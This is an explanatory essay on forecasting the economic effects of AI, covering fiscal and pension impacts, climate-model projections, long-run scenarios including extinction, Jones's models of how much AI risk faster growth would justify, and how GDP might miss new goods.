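Researchers have modelled AI booms that are much smaller than a growth explosion. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual US deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. But several effects could erase more than half of that gain: people might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, income might shift to more lightly taxed capital, interest rates might rise, and an AI arms race might increase defence spending. Fortune (2026)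 reports that labour-force participation falls by 3%, or about six million people, by 2036 in their disruptive scenarios.

The Budget Lab at Yale entered survey predictions about AI into a simple budget model. With strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, US debt would be about 100% of GDP in 2035, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people left the workforce and each received $5,500 a year in support, debt would be about 108% of GDP.

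*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) found that a boom could even widen deficits in Europe. European governments tax wages more heavily than profits. If the tax rates were 40% and 20%, a fall of five percentage points in workers' share of income would reduce government revenue by an amount equal to 1% of output. In the paper's main scenario for the EU, automation raises output by 12%. The deficit grows by almost 1% of output if health care, education and other public services expand as much as people want, but shrinks by 1.5% of output if governments keep those services at their present level. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

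With explosive growth, governments could easily afford today's services if they could tax the new income. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to zero, the tax rates in the example would raise 12 percentage points less revenue as a share of output, but output would be 58 times as large as under steady growth. However, Bastani and colleagues find that foreign ownership of a country's machines can widen its deficit even if public services do not expand, because the owners spend their income abroad and may also pay their taxes there.

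Explosive growth would also reduce old debts relative to GDP more reliably than new ones. Growth of 20% a year would halve a government's debt relative to GDP in about four and a half years if the debt carried a fixed real interest rate of 3% and the government borrowed nothing more. But the simple theory of interest rates implies that lenders who expected such growth would demand at least 20% interest, so debt that the government had to refinance would not shrink relative to GDP.

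### Pensions

The US Social Security retirement fund will run out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI. In the worked example, fast growth starts 19 years later, so Congress would have to deal with the shortfall long before it knew whether a growth explosion was coming.

How pensioners fared would depend largely on how the government adjusted their payments. A pension worth half the average income, if raised only in line with prices, would fall to 8% of the average after ten years of 20% annual growth. It would still buy as much as before, but the pensioner would have shared in almost none of the growth. Linking pensions to wages would help only if wages kept up with output. Bastani and colleagues find that either link would reduce the cost of pensions and other benefits relative to the economy, by enough to outweigh the wider deficit in their EU scenarios. Much of the budgetary gain from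 AI could therefore come from letting pensions fall behind the rest of the economy.

### Climate projections

Climate economists need growth forecasts because a larger economy usually emits more carbon and has more to lose from warming. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. They modeled one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which it resembles a second Industrial Revolution. Every row of the table except the last assumes weak climate policy.

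| | No AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Damage from one more tonne of CO₂ in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| Best carbon tax in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |

Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps people adapt to warming, so modest AI progress lowers the best carbon tax in their model. In the faster scenario, the extra emissions outweigh this benefit. Damage from the additional warming cancels about a quarter of the economic gains from AI under weak climate policy, but only about 1% under the best carbon tax.

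Even the faster scenario is far from explosive, and a model built for growth of 2% to 4% would be unreliable at 20%. An explosive economy might burn far more fuel, or it might replace its power stations within a few years. Governments don't have to set the carbon tax for 2100 now. Ye and colleagues find that the best near-term tax is slightly lower with fast AI progress than without AI, so governments could start with an ordinary climate policy and tighten it if growth accelerated.

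### Futures in which growth ends

A mixture also needs branches in which growth stops or reverses. Bostrom groups the possible long-run futures of humanity into four families:

- **Extinction.** Humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.
- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilisation repeatedly breaks down and recovers.
- **Plateau.** Technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level.
- **Posthumanity.** Technology or economic development changes the human condition radically, for example by extending lives enormously.

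A singularity would lead suddenly to the fourth family, but slow growth could lead there too. Bostrom thinks that recurrent collapse becomes less likely over longer periods, because each cycle could end in extinction or in a lasting breakthrough. A plateau might last longer, for instance under a very stable government that used surveillance to prevent change. Steady growth over 50 years is compatible with all four families, so someone could forecast 2076 well and still know little about which of them lies ahead.

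A forecaster also shouldn't treat booms and collapses as independent. Roodman, for example, models a boom that exhausts its natural resources. He considers climate change, nuclear winter and engineered pandemics the most likely causes of a large collapse, and a boom could make some of these dangers worse.

A possible collapse affects the value of future income much more than it affects average output. Suppose the chance of steady growth in the worked example is 85% instead of 90%, and there is a 5% chance that output in 50 years is half its present level. Average output is still 18, but an extra unit of income would be worth 2 after the collapse, which raises its average value from 0.335 to 0.416, above the 0.372 under steady growth. A 5% chance of collapse therefore more than offsets the effect of a 10% chance of explosive growth and makes saving more worthwhile. The savings would have to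 survive the collapse, so stored food or seeds might be more useful than shares.

A risk of extinction and a likely boom both make saving less worthwhile, but they call for different policies, so forecasters should report them separately.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

If AI might bring either great wealth or extinction, how much risk would the wealth justify? Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a simple case in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using it until

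value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

Jones puts the value of a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should use the AI until people value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, that threshold falls to five times, which people already exceed, so society should never start.

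The length of time depends on θ. When θ is 1 (logarithmic utility), consumption has to rise 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and involves a cumulative extinction risk of about one in three. When θ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and involves a 4% risk.

In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the largest acceptable chance of extinction.

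| θ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

A singularity would add little to well-being when θ is 2, because well-being then has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, death counts as 0, present American life as 6 and infinite consumption as 7. If consumption would otherwise never grow, people should accept a risk of death of up to one in seven to reach the limit immediately. Since ordinary growth would bring them closer to it anyway, the acceptable risk is half that, or about 7%.

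Longer lives matter more because this limit does not apply to them. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which can justify a much larger risk. Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up" and leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The models are therefore more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for recommending a particular level of risk.

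Governments could also pay to reduce the risk, though a forecaster who looked only at the median outcome would see no reason to do so. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

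### When GDP would miss the change

All these calculations treat output as a measure of how well off people are. But new goods can make life better while lowering real GDP growth, which weights each good by its share of spending.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes a hypothetical economy that starts with only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year once they are established. People soon have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their income on music. When music reaches half of spending, GDP grows by 3% a year, and growth eventually falls towards 1%. People are better off than if nobody had invented quartets, but measured GDP ends up lower.

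Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Measured growth stays constant even though every good has its own singularity. For example, anyone can now read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, but people still pay for new novels. If AI multiplied the number of new products, GDP could therefore grow at an ordinary rate even while the economy changed dramatically.

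In his own forecast, Trammell gives a one-in-three chance that something scarce, such as beaches or human attention, permanently holds GDP back before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Otherwise he expects machines to do everything, but his range for the peak growth rate is wide enough to leave a one-in-four chance of less than a tenfold rise. Together these give about an even chance (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2) that growth peaks at no more than ten times its present rate.

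Better price surveys could solve part of the measurement problem. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) used choice experiments to estimate how much people value free and new goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras. But Trammell points out that such estimates do not solve the problem that people want a different mix of goods as they get richer.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose measuring progress by how much people value their lives. Suppose workers demand an extra $1,370 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $13.7 million for one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. People will pay more to stay alive if their future looks better, whether because of higher incomes, new medicines or cleaner air. They will also pay more if they are richer and a dollar matters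 less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to remove this second effect:

growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate,

where ρ is people's impatience. In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimated that the value of a statistical life in the United States had grown by 6.0% a year since 1940, before adjusting for inflation. With ρ at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, well-being grew by 2.3% a year. Their later paper reports a more than fivefold rise since 1940, while the usual calculation from consumption gives roughly a doubling.

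The method counts new goods without pricing each one, but it is not yet precise enough to detect a singularity. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the estimated growth of well-being by the same amount. If the correct interest rate were four points above the rate on short-term government debt, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. The slides show a decline of 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, which is hard to believe.

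### Small chances that dominate the average

Critics can object that a mixture lets the least credible scenario determine the result. In the worked example, a one-in-a-million chance of 30% growth for 50 years would add 0.5 to mean output, as much as raising steady growth from 2% to about 2.4%. Giving any weight, however small, to a model with a mathematical singularity makes the mean infinite. Anyone could then raise the mean by describing a more extreme future, without new evidence.

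Physical limits rule out infinite output, but the mean would still depend heavily on where the forecaster set the limit. An upper limit on well-being works better because an extreme scenario can then add only a limited amount, though that limit is uncertain. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised it, which would explain why they find larger gains than the usual calculation gives. If AI raised it much further, a boom would be worth more than Jones's table implies.

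Reporting the scenarios separately avoids the problem of the average. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plot five paths for world output per person to 2050 in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. Readers can see that no single line represents them all. But unless one policy works well in every scenario, a government still needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each.

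Those probabilities should change with evidence. If an observation is four times as likely in the explosive branch as in the steady one, it raises the probability of the explosive branch from 10% to 31%. In the worked example, growth is 2% in both branches for the first 25 years, so GDP figures from that period would not change the probability, and a forecaster would have to watch the causes of growth instead.

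| Observation | Evidence for steady growth | Evidence for a break |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | stays near 2% | rises to about 7%, enough for 10% growth |
| AI research with a fixed number of chips | slows down | keeps speeding up |
| Return on capital during an investment boom | falls | holds steady |
| Price of a machine that can replace a worker | stays above $200,000 | falls to $50,000 or less |

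Before they see the data, forecasters should decide how much each observation would change their probabilities, so that they can't explain away an unwelcome result. The chances of collapse and extinction need separate evidence, such as whether developers can control their most capable systems and whether governments can contain an engineered pandemic.
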